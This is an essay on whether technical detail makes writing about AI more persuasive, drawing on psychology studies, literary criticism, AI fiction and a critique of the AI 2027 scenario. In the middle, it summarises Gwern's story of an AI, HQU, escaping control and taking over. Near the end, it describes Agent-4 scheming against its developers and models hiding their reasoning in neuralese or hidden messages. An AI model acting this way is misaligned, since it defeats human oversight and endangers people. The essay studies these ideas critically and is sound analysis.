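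Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that neuroscience impressed people only when it agreed with what they already thought. Readers who already fear an AI disaster may therefore be more impressed than sceptics by technical detail in a scenario that describes one.

The effect was larger when each person saw material both with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each saw only one version (0.18). In one experiment, a brain picture raised ratings by half a standard deviation if participants had first read a text without one, but had no effect on those who saw the picture first. Seeing both statements in the Linda problem at least gave people a chance to catch their mistake, whereas seeing text both with and without irrelevant neuroscience seems to make the plain version look less substantial. Few readers of a published scenario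 have a plainer version to compare it with, so 0.18 is the better guide.

### A meaningless equation

Equations are closer than brain scans to what appears in AI forecasts. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts, one about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

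Participants rated each abstract from 0 to 100. Eriksson then calculated how much higher the one with the equation scored than the other.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

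Only the advantages in the last three rows are statistically significant. Experience of reading research did not protect readers, since the equation worked at least as well on people who had read more than 100 reports as on those who had read between 10 and 100. To resist the equation, a reader apparently needs to be able to tell that it is meaningless. Eriksson points out that he did not test this, and that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between the groups.

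The participants rated the quality of the research but were not asked whether they believed its findings. These two kinds of question produced quite different results for neuroscience, so an equation in an AI forecast might raise a historian's opinion of the forecaster without changing her view of the forecast.

### A bar chart and a chemical formula

In *Blinded with Science* (online 2014, print 2016), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported a much larger effect, and on belief itself. They told participants about a drug that reduced the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%, and showed some of them a bar chart of the same two figures. According to *Blinded by non-science*, a press release from their university on Newswise, 96.6% of those who saw the chart believed that the drug worked. Without the chart, 21 of 31 people (68%) did. Another of their experiments used a chemical formula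 instead of a chart. People who saw the formula expected a drug to work for 5.9 hours, while those who read a description in words expected 3.8, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014).

Tal and Wansink argued that charts persuade because people associate them with science. They add in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015) that almost anyone can read a simple graph, so nobody could have thought the graph held expert knowledge missing from the text. But a chart can also help people understand a number, and a reader who better understands how well a drug works has a good reason to believe in it. Tal and Wansink tried to rule this out by asking participants half an hour later by what percentage the drug had reduced illness. That question tests memory of a number in the text, and people can remember a number without understanding it.

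Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested understanding more directly. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would all have caught a cold, and to estimate how many still would if they all took the drug. The text implies that 47 of every 87 would, so the best answer is about 11. In the first of their four experiments, with 123 participants, those who saw the chart made errors about two-thirds as large as the errors of those who did not. But the chart did not make them more likely to believe that the drug worked. Of those who saw it, 87% believed this, compared with 90% of those who did not see it.

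With 90% already convinced, the chart had little room to raise belief. Participants also rated the drug's effectiveness from 1 to 9, which left more room for an increase, but the chart did not raise those ratings either. The second and third experiments had similar results on belief, while the gain in understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. The fourth used only Americans, because the original participants had been American. From all four experiments, with 623 people in total, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart had probably helped understanding very slightly and persuasion even less.

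There are other reasons to doubt the original result. Its first two experiments had only about 60 people each. *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*, an article in Discover, reports that journals have retracted several of Wansink's other papers for problems such as unreliable data, though not this one at the time of the article. The study's chart also had only two bars, which is probably too simple to impress many readers. The graphs in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, show trends and projections that readers could not easily take in from prose, so their effect cannot be inferred from that of a two-bar chart.

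### Exact numbers

A writer who does not know how long a blackout would last can say "some days", "four to ten days" or "a week". The vaguer answer is more likely to be right, and the more exact one tells the reader more. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off by asking people to rank estimates in order of preference. In their model, people score an estimate roughly like this, and prefer the one with the lower score:

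score = |t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

Here *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the estimated range and *g* is the width of the range. The first term measures the error relative to the width, and the second penalizes vagueness. The weight α shows how much a person cares about an informative answer.

Suppose a grid controller uses 45,000 chips. One forecaster had estimated 40,000 to 42,000, and another 20,000 to 100,000. Only the second range contains the true number. With chips counted in thousands and α, the weight on being informed, set to 1, the narrow estimate scores 4/2 + ln(2), or about 2.7, and the wide one scores 15/80 + ln(80), or about 4.6. Lower scores are better, so a person with this weight would prefer the narrow estimate even though it was wrong. Someone who cared less about being informed, with an α of 0.3, would prefer the wide one.

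This preference can be sensible, because an estimate that is slightly off may be more useful than one too vague to act on. Yaniv and Foster (1997) suggested judging estimates as communication between the people who make them and those who use them to make decisions. A forecaster who expects readers to want a definite answer has a reason to give one, even if she doubts it.

People also give exact answers when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, because an answer vague enough to be safe would have seemed useless. Some avoided the problem by answering "don't know" when they could. Scenario writers have few chances to do that. If the story needs a blackout, it has to begin at some point, and naming a month reads better than admitting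 that the timing can't be predicted.

This research explains why writers supply exact figures and readers welcome them, but it doesn't show that an exact number makes the surrounding story more believable. The participants were not judging stories, and people can prefer an estimate without believing it.

### When plain language works better

*The Jury Expert* describes an experiment in which people found product descriptions with scientific-sounding terms they could not understand more convincing than those without. But jargon can also put people off. In *Jargon as a Barrier to Effective Science Communication* (2019), Bullock and colleagues gave 650 people texts about new technologies, written either with jargon or in plainer words. The jargon made the texts harder to process, and people who read it resisted the message more, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less.

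The difference in subject may explain part of this conflict. People choosing a face cream do not expect to follow the chemistry, so they may take a strange chemical name as a sign of expertise. Someone deciding whether to support a new technology may want to follow the case for it, and may take difficulty in doing so as a sign that something is wrong. If jargon makes technology seem riskier, it might make an AI disaster story more frightening even as it makes the writer less persuasive.

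The effect of technical language also depends on the quality of the explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Technical Language* (2021), a study of beliefs about COVID-19 vaccines, Silas and colleagues gave 996 people an explanation of how vaccination and herd immunity work. The explanation was either good or circular, and either plain or full of unnecessary technical language. The technical language raised ratings of the circular explanation and lowered ratings of the good one. Väth's students reacted similarly to the brain sentence. This may be because unnecessary technical language makes it harder to see whether an explanation explains anything, which helps explanations that don't.

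Plain language can itself make a text more persuasive. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), Scharrer and colleagues showed that lay readers were more persuaded by scientific arguments when the texts were easy to understand. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), they used real articles and found that lay readers agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in their own judgement, after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. Popular writers also leave out qualifications and choose livelier examples, so this difference may not be due to vocabulary alone, but in the earlier study they had found a similar effect with texts written for the experiment.

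Scharrer and colleagues warned that people who read an easy text may forget that it leaves out most of what an expert would want to know, whereas struggling with a text reminds them that they may need an expert to judge it. The third blackout story is easy to read because it has no jargon and gives a reason for every step, so it could leave readers too confident that they understand how power grids fail.

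Plain writing can still include signs of science. Thomm and Bromme (2012), in *"It Should at Least Seem Scientific!"*, varied the style of online texts about scientific topics. Lay readers found the texts more credible when they included features of scientific writing such as citations and information about how researchers reached their results. A sentence such as "engineers tested the backup controllers on a simulated grid" uses no difficult words but gives readers some idea of where a claim came from. Unlike an irrelevant equation, it also gives them something they could check. However, most readers won't check, and they would find an invented test just as credible as a real one.

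### Many facts at once

In the largest study of factual detail and persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models that tried to change their minds. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it up to 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Conversations with more checkable factual claims tended to change people's minds more, and the density of these claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

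The team assessed the accuracy of about 467,000 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones, and a person in the middle of a conversation has little chance to notice the errors. The result therefore doesn't show that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths.

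These claims were relevant to the issue under discussion, unlike the brain sentence and the equation. If a model argues for a tax by citing what happened in five countries that adopted it, and the claims are true, the listener has better grounds for changing her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured a different outcome, attitude change, on which irrelevant neuroscience had almost no effect. Some of the effect may still have come from the sheer number of claims, because the experiments did not vary that number while holding everything else constant. The models could also answer each person's objections, which a printed scenario cannot do.

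### Which readers, which details

Experts are less likely to be swayed by irrelevant technical material, but only in their own field. Bennett and McLaughlin's review of earlier work found that scientists from other disciplines, and people who had taken only a few neuroscience courses, still rated explanations higher when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. People who did well on tests of careful thinking or logic were about as susceptible as everyone else. An economist reading about chip architecture is therefore probably about as susceptible as a novice.

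An expert can also learn more from relevant detail. A grid engineer knows whether 30 milliseconds is a reasonable response time, so she can judge the writer partly by whether the figure is right. This may be one reason machine-learning researchers tend to prefer technical texts about AI risk, though such texts may also contain better arguments.

The experiments suggest different effects for different kinds of addition, and they have tested lay readers far more than experts.

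| What the writer adds | Lay readers | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant technical material, to a weak explanation | They like it slightly more but hardly believe it more. | They are unimpressed or like it less. |
| Irrelevant technical material, to a good explanation | Results vary, and some readers like it less. | They like it less. |
| Jargon that makes the text hard to follow | They usually resist it more, though it can help to sell a product. | Little tested |
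| Sources, methods and relevant facts | They find it more credible and more persuasive, even when some of the facts are false. | Little tested |

Technical language therefore helps a writer most when it adds information relevant to the claim, or when the explanation is too weak to satisfy readers on its own and they cannot tell that the technical language is irrelevant. It has little effect on readers who know the field or already have a clear explanation, and it backfires when it makes a good explanation harder to follow.

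On this evidence, the chip count and response time in the second blackout story would probably make lay readers think a little better of the writer but barely change their estimate of how likely a blackout is. The same two numbers might do more harm than good in the third story, because they would interrupt reasoning that readers can already follow. A paragraph on past grid failures, with dates and sources, would be more likely to change readers' estimate, even if the writer got some of the failures wrong, as long as no one looked them up.

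## How does technical detail work in fiction about AI?

Novelists invent model names and dates, and readers don't expect evidence for them. Literary critics have therefore asked how a detail can make a world convincing when readers know it is invented. Critics work by close reading and seldom test their claims on readers, so their answers are best treated as hypotheses. They disagree about whether a story convinces readers through its reasoning or only through the appearance of reasoning.

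### The barometer

In "The Reality Effect" (1968), the French critic Roland Barthes began with a room in Gustave Flaubert's story "A Simple Heart". According to *Realism and the Novel*, the room contains an old piano with a heap of boxes on it and a barometer above. Barthes thought the piano showed that the family had some standing and the boxes suggested disorder, but he could find no such purpose for the barometer.

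Readers usually assume that each element of a story prepares for another, so a detail that connects with nothing can look like a mistake, as The Brooklyn Rail's *Critics Page* (2019) explains. Barthes argued that Flaubert's barometer is convincing because it has no function. Real rooms contain objects that serve no story, so a pointless object suggests that Flaubert was recording a real room. Barthes summed up what such details convey as "we are the real". He found the same device in a history by Jules Michelet, who mentions a little door in a prison cell.

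The barometer and the piano are incidental details, since the plot would work without them. Barthes was interested in a narrower class of details, those that don't reveal character or mood either. The name Corvane-4 in the second blackout story belongs to this class.

Useless details may make a scene feel real without making its events seem more likely. In the mountaineer problem of Tentori and colleagues, some participants wrongly judged a description more likely when it included an extra detail. Few of these errors involved the useless detail, an umbrella. However, the participants judged one-line descriptions, and a useless detail may affect readers' judgements more in a long story.

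### Reasoning, or the look of it

The critic Darko Suvin (2014), in *Estrangement and Cognition*, a reprint of an essay from the 1970s, gave reasoning a much larger role. He defined science fiction by the interaction of estrangement and cognition. Estrangement makes the familiar world look strange by setting another beside it, and cognition lets the reader understand that other world rationally. The two worlds differ because of some novelty, which Suvin called the *novum*. He contrasted the novum with the flying carpet of folk tales. A folk tale moves the reader to a world where some carpets fly, and the reader isn't meant to believe that one could fly where there is gravity. Science fiction writers treat a strange thing as a problem and explore where it leads.

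Suvin's "cognition" includes history and the social sciences, as *Beyond Suvin* (Bartolotta, 2022) points out, so he was not asking for more technology. He also considered stories that add one new device to the ordinary world, such as Jules Verne's moon missile, a lower stage of the genre. The third blackout story does well by his standard, though it gives no chip counts.

In *Definitions* (2013), a book chapter first published in 2000, Carl Freedman kept Suvin's definition but objected that if real cognition defines the genre, a critic has to settle questions of physics or even theology before classifying a novel. C. S. Lewis's novels about space travel and planetary angels, for example, are rational only if Christianity is true. Freedman therefore replaced cognition with a "cognition effect", modelling the name on Barthes's "reality effect". A story has this effect if it presents its world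 as one that reason can account for, whether or not reason really can. Lewis wrote as though his angels could exist in our universe. J. R. R. Tolkien held much the same religious values, but he put his hobbits and orcs in a world cut off from ours and did not aim for the effect.

Freedman also discusses Isaac Asimov's 1956 mystery story "The Dying Night". Its solution depends on Mercury always keeping the same side towards the sun, so that parts of the planet have permanent night. Astronomers believed this until 1965, when new evidence disproved it. Asimov joked that he wished they "would get these things right to begin with", and he left the story unchanged.

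The story's claim about Mercury's rotation is essential, because the solution fails without it, and the claim was well supported when Asimov wrote. It is wrong, but the story still reads as rational detection. So a story's air of rationality doesn't show that its claims are true. Freedman adds that the easiest way to create that air is to reason properly, which he thinks most science fiction does.

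In *Cognition as Ideology* (2009), the novelist China Miéville argued that if a story can have the effect without sound reasoning, something else must be able to produce it, and that this is the author's authority. In his view, readers accept the science because the writer sounds like someone who knows. They may believe they are following an argument when they are deferring to an expert, or to someone who imitates one. Freedman later replied in a book about Miéville's novels.

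The critics' dispute about the genre is also about detail and reasoning. Suppose the third blackout story convinces a reader. On Suvin's theory, the steps from the single supplier to the shared fault convinced her. On Freedman's, steps that only looked sound could have convinced her just as well. If Miéville is right, an equally confident writer might have convinced her by citing 48,000 chips and a response time.

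An experimenter could compare these theories by removing the reasons from one copy of a story and the signs of expertise from another. Eriksson's experiment with a meaningless equation comes close to such a test. The equation impressed readers from the humanities but not those from the sciences, which supports Miéville's theory only for readers who can't judge the technical material themselves.

### Upkeep, research papers and endnotes

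Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is a novella about a company, Blue Gamma, that sells digital creatures called digients. Digients live in an online world, Data Earth, and learn slowly from the people who raise them. The scene where Ana, a former zookeeper, first sees some digients includes incidental details, such as a tiger cub sliding beads along a wire and a panda examining a toy car.

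Chiang can explain an AI's behaviour without jargon, as in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2010). A customer writes on a forum that she praised her digient, Natasha, for hugging another digient that had fallen over, and that Natasha then pushed over a different one. The post is funny, but any parent could also follow the mechanism it describes, in which praise for comforting the injured gives a learner a reason to injure someone.

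The plot of Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* depends on the cost of maintaining digients, its AI characters. Blue Gamma, the company that made them, collapses, and users leave the virtual world Data Earth for a newer platform. The digients can follow only if someone adapts their software, Neuroblast, which is expensive. These details are essential, since a cheap conversion would end the crisis. An earlier episode, described in Kara.Reviews' review of the same title, isn't essential to the crisis but prepares readers for it. A digient picks up a swear word, and an executive has it restored to an earlier state, which erases everything it has learned since. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, found commerce so central that he suggested replacing "Objects" in the title with "Products".

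Chiang cites no research, but anyone who has lost a favourite program because its maker closed can judge this part of the story. That experience supports the claim that if people become attached to creatures that depend on commercial software, a business failure can strand them. It doesn't support the idea that such creatures will exist or take years to raise. *Link Fiction Ted Chiang The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls some elements "a bit implausible", but mentions that a real AI project, OpenCog, once planned to make virtual pets.

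In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022) uses far more technical material and tries to build a catastrophe out of known kinds of machine learning. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment in which a program, HQU, evolves to earn higher rewards on many tasks. Overnight, HQU processes an old web page about "Clippy", a fictional AI that turns on its makers, and the description matches its own situation. HQU puts the probability that it is Clippy at 0.001%. But Clippy would win an enormous reward by taking over the computers that set its score, so even that chance is worth acting on. HQU begins to act as Clippy would, treats its own actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and breaks out through a badly written website.

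Most of the story's technical names, such as "TPUv10-4096", are incidental. The essential details are that MoogleBook connects HQU to the live internet, that nobody is watching at three in the morning, and that HQU acts on an idea it considers almost certainly false. The rule that companies must report any experiment above 50,000 petaflop-days (a measure of computation) is partly essential. Gwern could have chosen another limit, but the experiment has to stay below it because reporting would have required a month's notice and an ethics board's approval.

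An annotated version of the story links to research papers. These can show that the ingredients exist, for example that evolutionary search can discover learning methods, but not that the ingredients would combine overnight into a program with a concept of itself. Gwern acknowledges that HQU needed luck and leaves open what gave it its advantage, suggesting a lucky line of code, a deeper network, a hardware fault and several other causes. Support theory implies that a list like this could make the breakthrough seem more likely. It is also a fair way to handle an unpredictable cause, because the plot doesn't depend on any one item.

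Readers can check some of the numbers in Gwern's story against each other. HQU's probability of being Clippy reaches 0.1% and then rises by "1 log odds" an hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, and odds of 1 to 999 become even after about seven hours (ln 999 ≈ 6.9). This fits the plot, because the researcher is in bed and seven hours is roughly a night's sleep. But the calculation only shows that the story is consistent, not that a real program would reason this way.

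Two technically informed readers raised objections. One pointed out that Clippy gets money by exploiting cryptographic proofs based on floating-point numbers, a rounded format for storing decimals that nobody uses for such proofs. This made the reader begin to doubt the writer's knowledge in general. The story explains that the currency's designers chose the odd arithmetic to hide a flaw of their own, and Clippy could also have stolen the money elsewhere. The other reader asked why slightly simpler programs had not already taken over the world if computing power was so plentiful. This objection is more serious because it concerns the story's reasoning, so changing a detail would not resolve it.

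P. W. Singer and August Cole's *Burn-In* (2020) is a thriller in which an FBI agent and her robot partner pursue a terrorist through an automated Washington. The Modern War Institute reports that it includes hundreds of notes, and C4ISRNET's *Five ‘burn-in’ questions on ‘the real robotic revolution’* puts the number of technological trends in it at more than 300. According to Singer's website, "every tech, trend, and scene" comes from real research. In an interview for Washingtonian's *These Wonks Study the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Singer and Cole described such "useful fiction" as a deliberate way to share policy research.

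Small Wars Journal praises the notes for their detailed definition of AI. The notes mostly show that a technology exists or that someone is developing it. But the plot requires a city to depend on such systems and a terrorist to be able to turn them against the city, and a note about an existing robot is weak evidence for either.

Some reviewers went quickly from mentioning the notes to making claims about the future. Diplomatic Courier's review, *Burn-In*, credits the notes with showing the story's "real-world grounding", and O'Donnell mentions them just before declaring, "There's no sci-fi here". The novelist Daniel H. Wilson called the book's world "our maximum probability future". At most this could mean that no equally detailed future is more likely, and a future with hundreds of specific details would still be very improbable. Rick Howard (2020) was more precise in *Burn-In*, a review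 for a list of recommended cybersecurity books. He wrote that the novel "gets the cybersecurity details right", but did not recommend it for the list.

Chiang gives no references, but ordinary readers can question his decisive steps more easily than those of the other writers. Gwern and the two thriller writers give readers more to look up, but most of it only helps them check whether the technical components exist. Readers must still use their own judgement or trust the writer on the steps that decide the outcome.

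### What readers take away from a story

A reader can accept that Clippy escaped in the story and still think that no real program could do it. Following a story requires only accepting what happens in it. Finding out whether stories also change readers' beliefs about the world requires experiments.

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a story relates to readers' beliefs. Participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient on leave from an institution stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then answered questions about how absorbed they had been, such as whether they had pictured the events and felt involved in them. More absorbed readers agreed more with views the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and noticed fewer false notes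 in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

Some people may become more absorbed because they already share a story's outlook. Green and Brock addressed this in a further experiment by giving some participants instructions designed to reduce absorption. Those participants also agreed less with the story's views. So absorption seems to cause some of the change in readers' views, even though one fictional murder is poor evidence about psychiatric patients in general.

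Readers can also absorb individual facts from a story into their general knowledge. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues gave people short stories containing correct and false statements about the world, and later tested their general knowledge. Correct statements improved their answers, and false ones led to errors. People who repeated a false statement often believed they had known it before the experiment. In later work by Marsh and Lisa Fazio, readers still relied on the stories after being warned that they contained errors.

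This makes incidental details more important than their role in the plot suggests. A reader of Gwern's story might find the takeover implausible and still remember that some cryptocurrencies rely on floating-point proofs. Readers of *Burn-In* might likewise learn correct facts about existing robots, as Singer and Cole hope, without changing their minds about whether the main events will happen.

In *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012), Markus Appel and Barbara Malečkar gave different readers the same story, labelled as fact, as fiction or as a fake, meaning a false account that its author had passed off as true. The story was about equally persuasive when labelled fact or fiction, but less persuasive when labelled a fake. Perhaps readers assume that a novelist who invents the characters still describes the world honestly, but don't trust someone who set out to deceive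 them. If so, calling an AI scenario fiction would do little to limit its influence, and the same may hold for story passages inside nonfiction forecasts.

None of these experiments varied technical detail or used stories about future AI, so they don't show how vividness affects readers of stories about AI risk. Detail could strengthen or weaken a reader's absorption. The toy car and the beads help her picture the digients, but a paragraph on batch sizes may make her stop to work out what it means, which may weaken her absorption and make her more likely to notice something implausible. A story with more technical detail is therefore not necessarily more persuasive.

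### Scoring stories against events

In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, James Yu (2026) tried to find out which stories best anticipated real AI by scoring each work from 0 to 5 on 15 features of how AI actually developed. These features cover how people created AI, what it can do and how they deployed it. He converted the scores in each category to a mark out of 10 and combined them into a total out of 100. He does not state the weights, but 40%, 35% and 25% reproduce the totals of his top five. The last column shows the totals with equal weights.

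| Work | Creation | Capabilities | Deployment | Yu's total | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 | 67 |
| Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 | 60 |
| Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 | 61 |
| Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 | 60 |
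| Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 | 63 |

Chiang stays first either way, but *Avogadro Corp* moves from fifth to second among these five. So the ranking below first place depends on weights Yu doesn't defend and on differences of a few points in one person's subjective scores.

Chiang's novella received full marks for economics, distribution, gradual improvement and human feedback, but only 1 out of 5 for scaling, the improvement that comes from training larger models on more data. Yu also found no story from before 2017 that clearly describes the attention mechanism used in today's language models. These findings give some support to the idea that writers can foresee how people will live with a technology better than how it will work.

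The method makes success look easier than it was. Yu chose the features after seeing how AI turned out, and picked famous stories from a literature so large that some were bound to match by chance. A story earns marks for its matches but loses none for most of its false claims. *Aurora* gets 5 for its handling of language even though its ship runs partly on a quantum computer. Yu also doesn't separate essential from incidental details, or consider whether a writer had good reasons for a successful guess.

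In Heinlein's novel, Mike, a computer on the moon, learns about humour from two people who sort its collection of jokes into categories. Yu gives the novel a score of 5 for human feedback, because developers now train AI systems on human judgements. But Mike first becomes conscious when engineers give it more electronic components than a human brain has neurons, and nobody built the AI systems of the 2020s that way. The novel describes both ideas in specific technical detail, and a reader in 1966 could not have told from that detail which one would resemble real AI.

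## How does technical detail work in nonfiction AI scenarios?

A forecast written as a story has to be readable and give people reason to expect the future it describes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by five authors in April 2025, tries to do both. It describes a race between an American and a Chinese company to build AI that outperforms people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. The team called the scenario their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but they also said it was one of many possible futures. Both claims can be true, because even the most likely course of events over several years may be very unlikely, but a reader may remember only one of the claims.

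### The story and its supporting material

AI 2027 moves month by month from the middle of 2025. To avoid singling out a real company, it follows a fictional one called OpenBrain, which trains a series of models from Agent-0 to Agent-5 and has a Chinese rival called DeepCent. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which the race continues and humanity dies out. On the website, a panel of statistics changes as the reader scrolls, and the text has many footnotes and expandable explanatory boxes. Five research supplements cover computing power, the arrival of superhuman coding, the pace of progress after that, the goals of AI systems and the theft of models. The website's *Research* page presents them as support for forecasts that the main text could not fully justify.

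The footnotes in *AI 2027* serve very different purposes. One contains a prediction that AI agents in mid-2025 will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, which readers could later check. Another gives an estimate of what OpenBrain pays people to record themselves working, multiplying 20,000 full-time workers by $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year to get $4 billion. In a third, the authors admit that they chose a particular type of defence contract only to be concrete. A fourth divides the people who know about Agent-2 into 200 researchers and 50 officials, with exactly ten from the Department of Energy. Each footnote appears in the text as a small raised number, so readers who don't open the notes can't tell which details are backed by evidence and which only make the scenario more concrete.

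The most technical passage in AI 2027 is probably the box on how Chinese spies steal Agent-2. They copy the model in 100-gigabyte pieces from 25 servers, at less than one gigabyte a second each, so that nobody notices a jump in traffic. The pieces add up to 2.5 terabytes, the size that AI 2027 gives for the whole file. But it also gives the model five trillion "half-precision" parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which would normally take up two bytes each, or 10 terabytes in total. At one gigabyte a second, copying each server's share would then take about seven minutes instead of less than two. The theft would still fit easily into the two hours that the scenario allows, so the mistake doesn't affect the plot. Few readers would notice it, and the passage probably seems expert to most of them whether or not the arithmetic is right.

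AI 2027 also stays precise as its forecast becomes less certain. It says that its account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends, while events in 2027 are much harder to predict and could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Yet for July 2027 it gives OpenBrain a net approval rating of −35%, with 25% approving, 60% disapproving and 15% unsure. A reader who judges confidence by the precision of the numbers will think the authors know as much about 2027 as about 2025.

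### From Agent-2 to Agent-3

In the scenario AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human research engineers by January 2027, and it triples the speed of work on algorithms at OpenBrain, a fictional company. By March, three data centres full of its copies are producing training data, and two more are updating its parameters. Thousands of these copies help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. The company combines them in Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it.

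One breakthrough in *AI 2027* is "neuralese", a way for a language model to reason without writing its thoughts as text. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. To reason for longer than one pass through its layers allows, it has to write its intermediate thoughts as tokens and read them back. *AI 2027* calculates that a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, roughly as much as a single number inside the model. Between its layers, the model passes thousands of such numbers at once. Feeding these numbers back to its early layers might transmit over 1,000 times more information than text does, but people could no longer read the model's thoughts.

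AI 2027 cites a 2024 Meta paper that implemented neuralese, and explains why, as far as its writers knew, the leading companies had not adopted it by April 2025. In ordinary training, a model can predict many tokens in parallel because the whole text is already there. With neuralese, it has to work through them one at a time, which wastes computing power. AI 2027 forecasts that by April 2027 research will have reduced this waste and increased the benefit of neuralese, but the box on neuralese gives no argument for that date.

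The other breakthrough is iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means spending extra computation to get better answers than a model gives immediately, and distillation means training the model to give answers that good without the extra computation. Repeating the two steps can keep improving the model. AlphaGo, the scenario's example, searched through possible moves and learned from the results until it played Go better than any human. The method works well when a program can check the answer, as in Go and much of mathematics and coding. In the scenario, models have now become good enough at judging less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a report, for the method to work there too, but there is no explanation of how they learned to do this.

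The March 2027 date for the superhuman coder comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which mainly extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and has no term for neuralese or distillation. The pace of research after that date comes from another supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which takes the coder's arrival that month as given. It estimates that the coder would make algorithmic progress five times faster, while the story uses four. Research would speed up much less than coding because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. For example, if coding took 80% of research time and became 100 times faster, research as a whole would go about 4.8 times faster.

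| Step in the story | What the authors offer in support | What they assert |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason in neuralese | An explanation, a calculation and a 2024 paper | Research makes it worthwhile by April 2027 |
| Models learn from their own best work | AlphaGo, and progress in mathematics and coding | Models can reliably judge work that has no clear right answer |
| Agent-3 codes better than any human by March 2027 | A trend in task length | The two breakthroughs produce the improvement that the trend predicts |
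| Research speeds up fourfold | A breakdown of research work that gives fivefold | The sizes of the remaining delays |

The trend in task length could continue without neuralese, so superhuman coding does not require it. But Agent-4 later schemes against OpenBrain, which would be harder if people could read its thoughts. "AI 2027" acknowledges this and suggests that models might instead think in an artificial language or hide messages in innocent-looking English. If the English remained mostly honest, it says, people would notice such scheming much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

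### Marcus on the missing mechanism

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that *AI 2027* relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. He compares it to Michael Crichton's novels because it reads like a thriller but has the interactive graphs and citations of a scientific work. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he points out that the scenario switches from technology to politics when it would otherwise have to explain how something works. For example, readers learn about Agent-3's abilities from how the president and his advisers react after a briefing. He also points out that the language starts out neutral but later becomes emotional and describes the AI systems as if they were people.

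His main objection is that each Agent is more impressive than the last, but *AI 2027* doesn't explain how OpenBrain builds them. He dismisses neuralese, "whatever that is", as an invention like *Star Trek*'s positronic brain. He also doubts that Agent-2 could become much more capable by learning from data produced by its own copies. Companies can generate endless mathematics problems because a program can check the answers, but nobody can check a model's account of how India and Pakistan would fight a drone war or how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy.

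Marcus is wrong about neuralese, since the box explains how it would work and what has held it back. He also mixes up two steps, because the passage he quotes to show that Agent-2 appears "by magic" describes how Agent-2 helps to produce its successor. But his point about checking answers exposes a real gap, which Kokotajlo and Lifland partly concede in their supplement on the pace of progress. They write that good answers are hard to identify in research tasks such as predicting the most promising breakthroughs, and that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker". They reply with a thin argument that the same is true of many coding tasks, which AI would by then have mastered, so perhaps the same methods would work "with a bit of extra tinkering".

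Marcus has more respect for the supplement on superhuman coding, which he calls thoughtful. But he objects that it shows only that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027, while the scenario's ending also requires AI systems to develop drives of their own and act against humanity. He adds that vivid scenarios remind him of the Linda problem, and he multiplies guessed probabilities to show how small the chance of the full story could be.

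### A curve that reaches infinity

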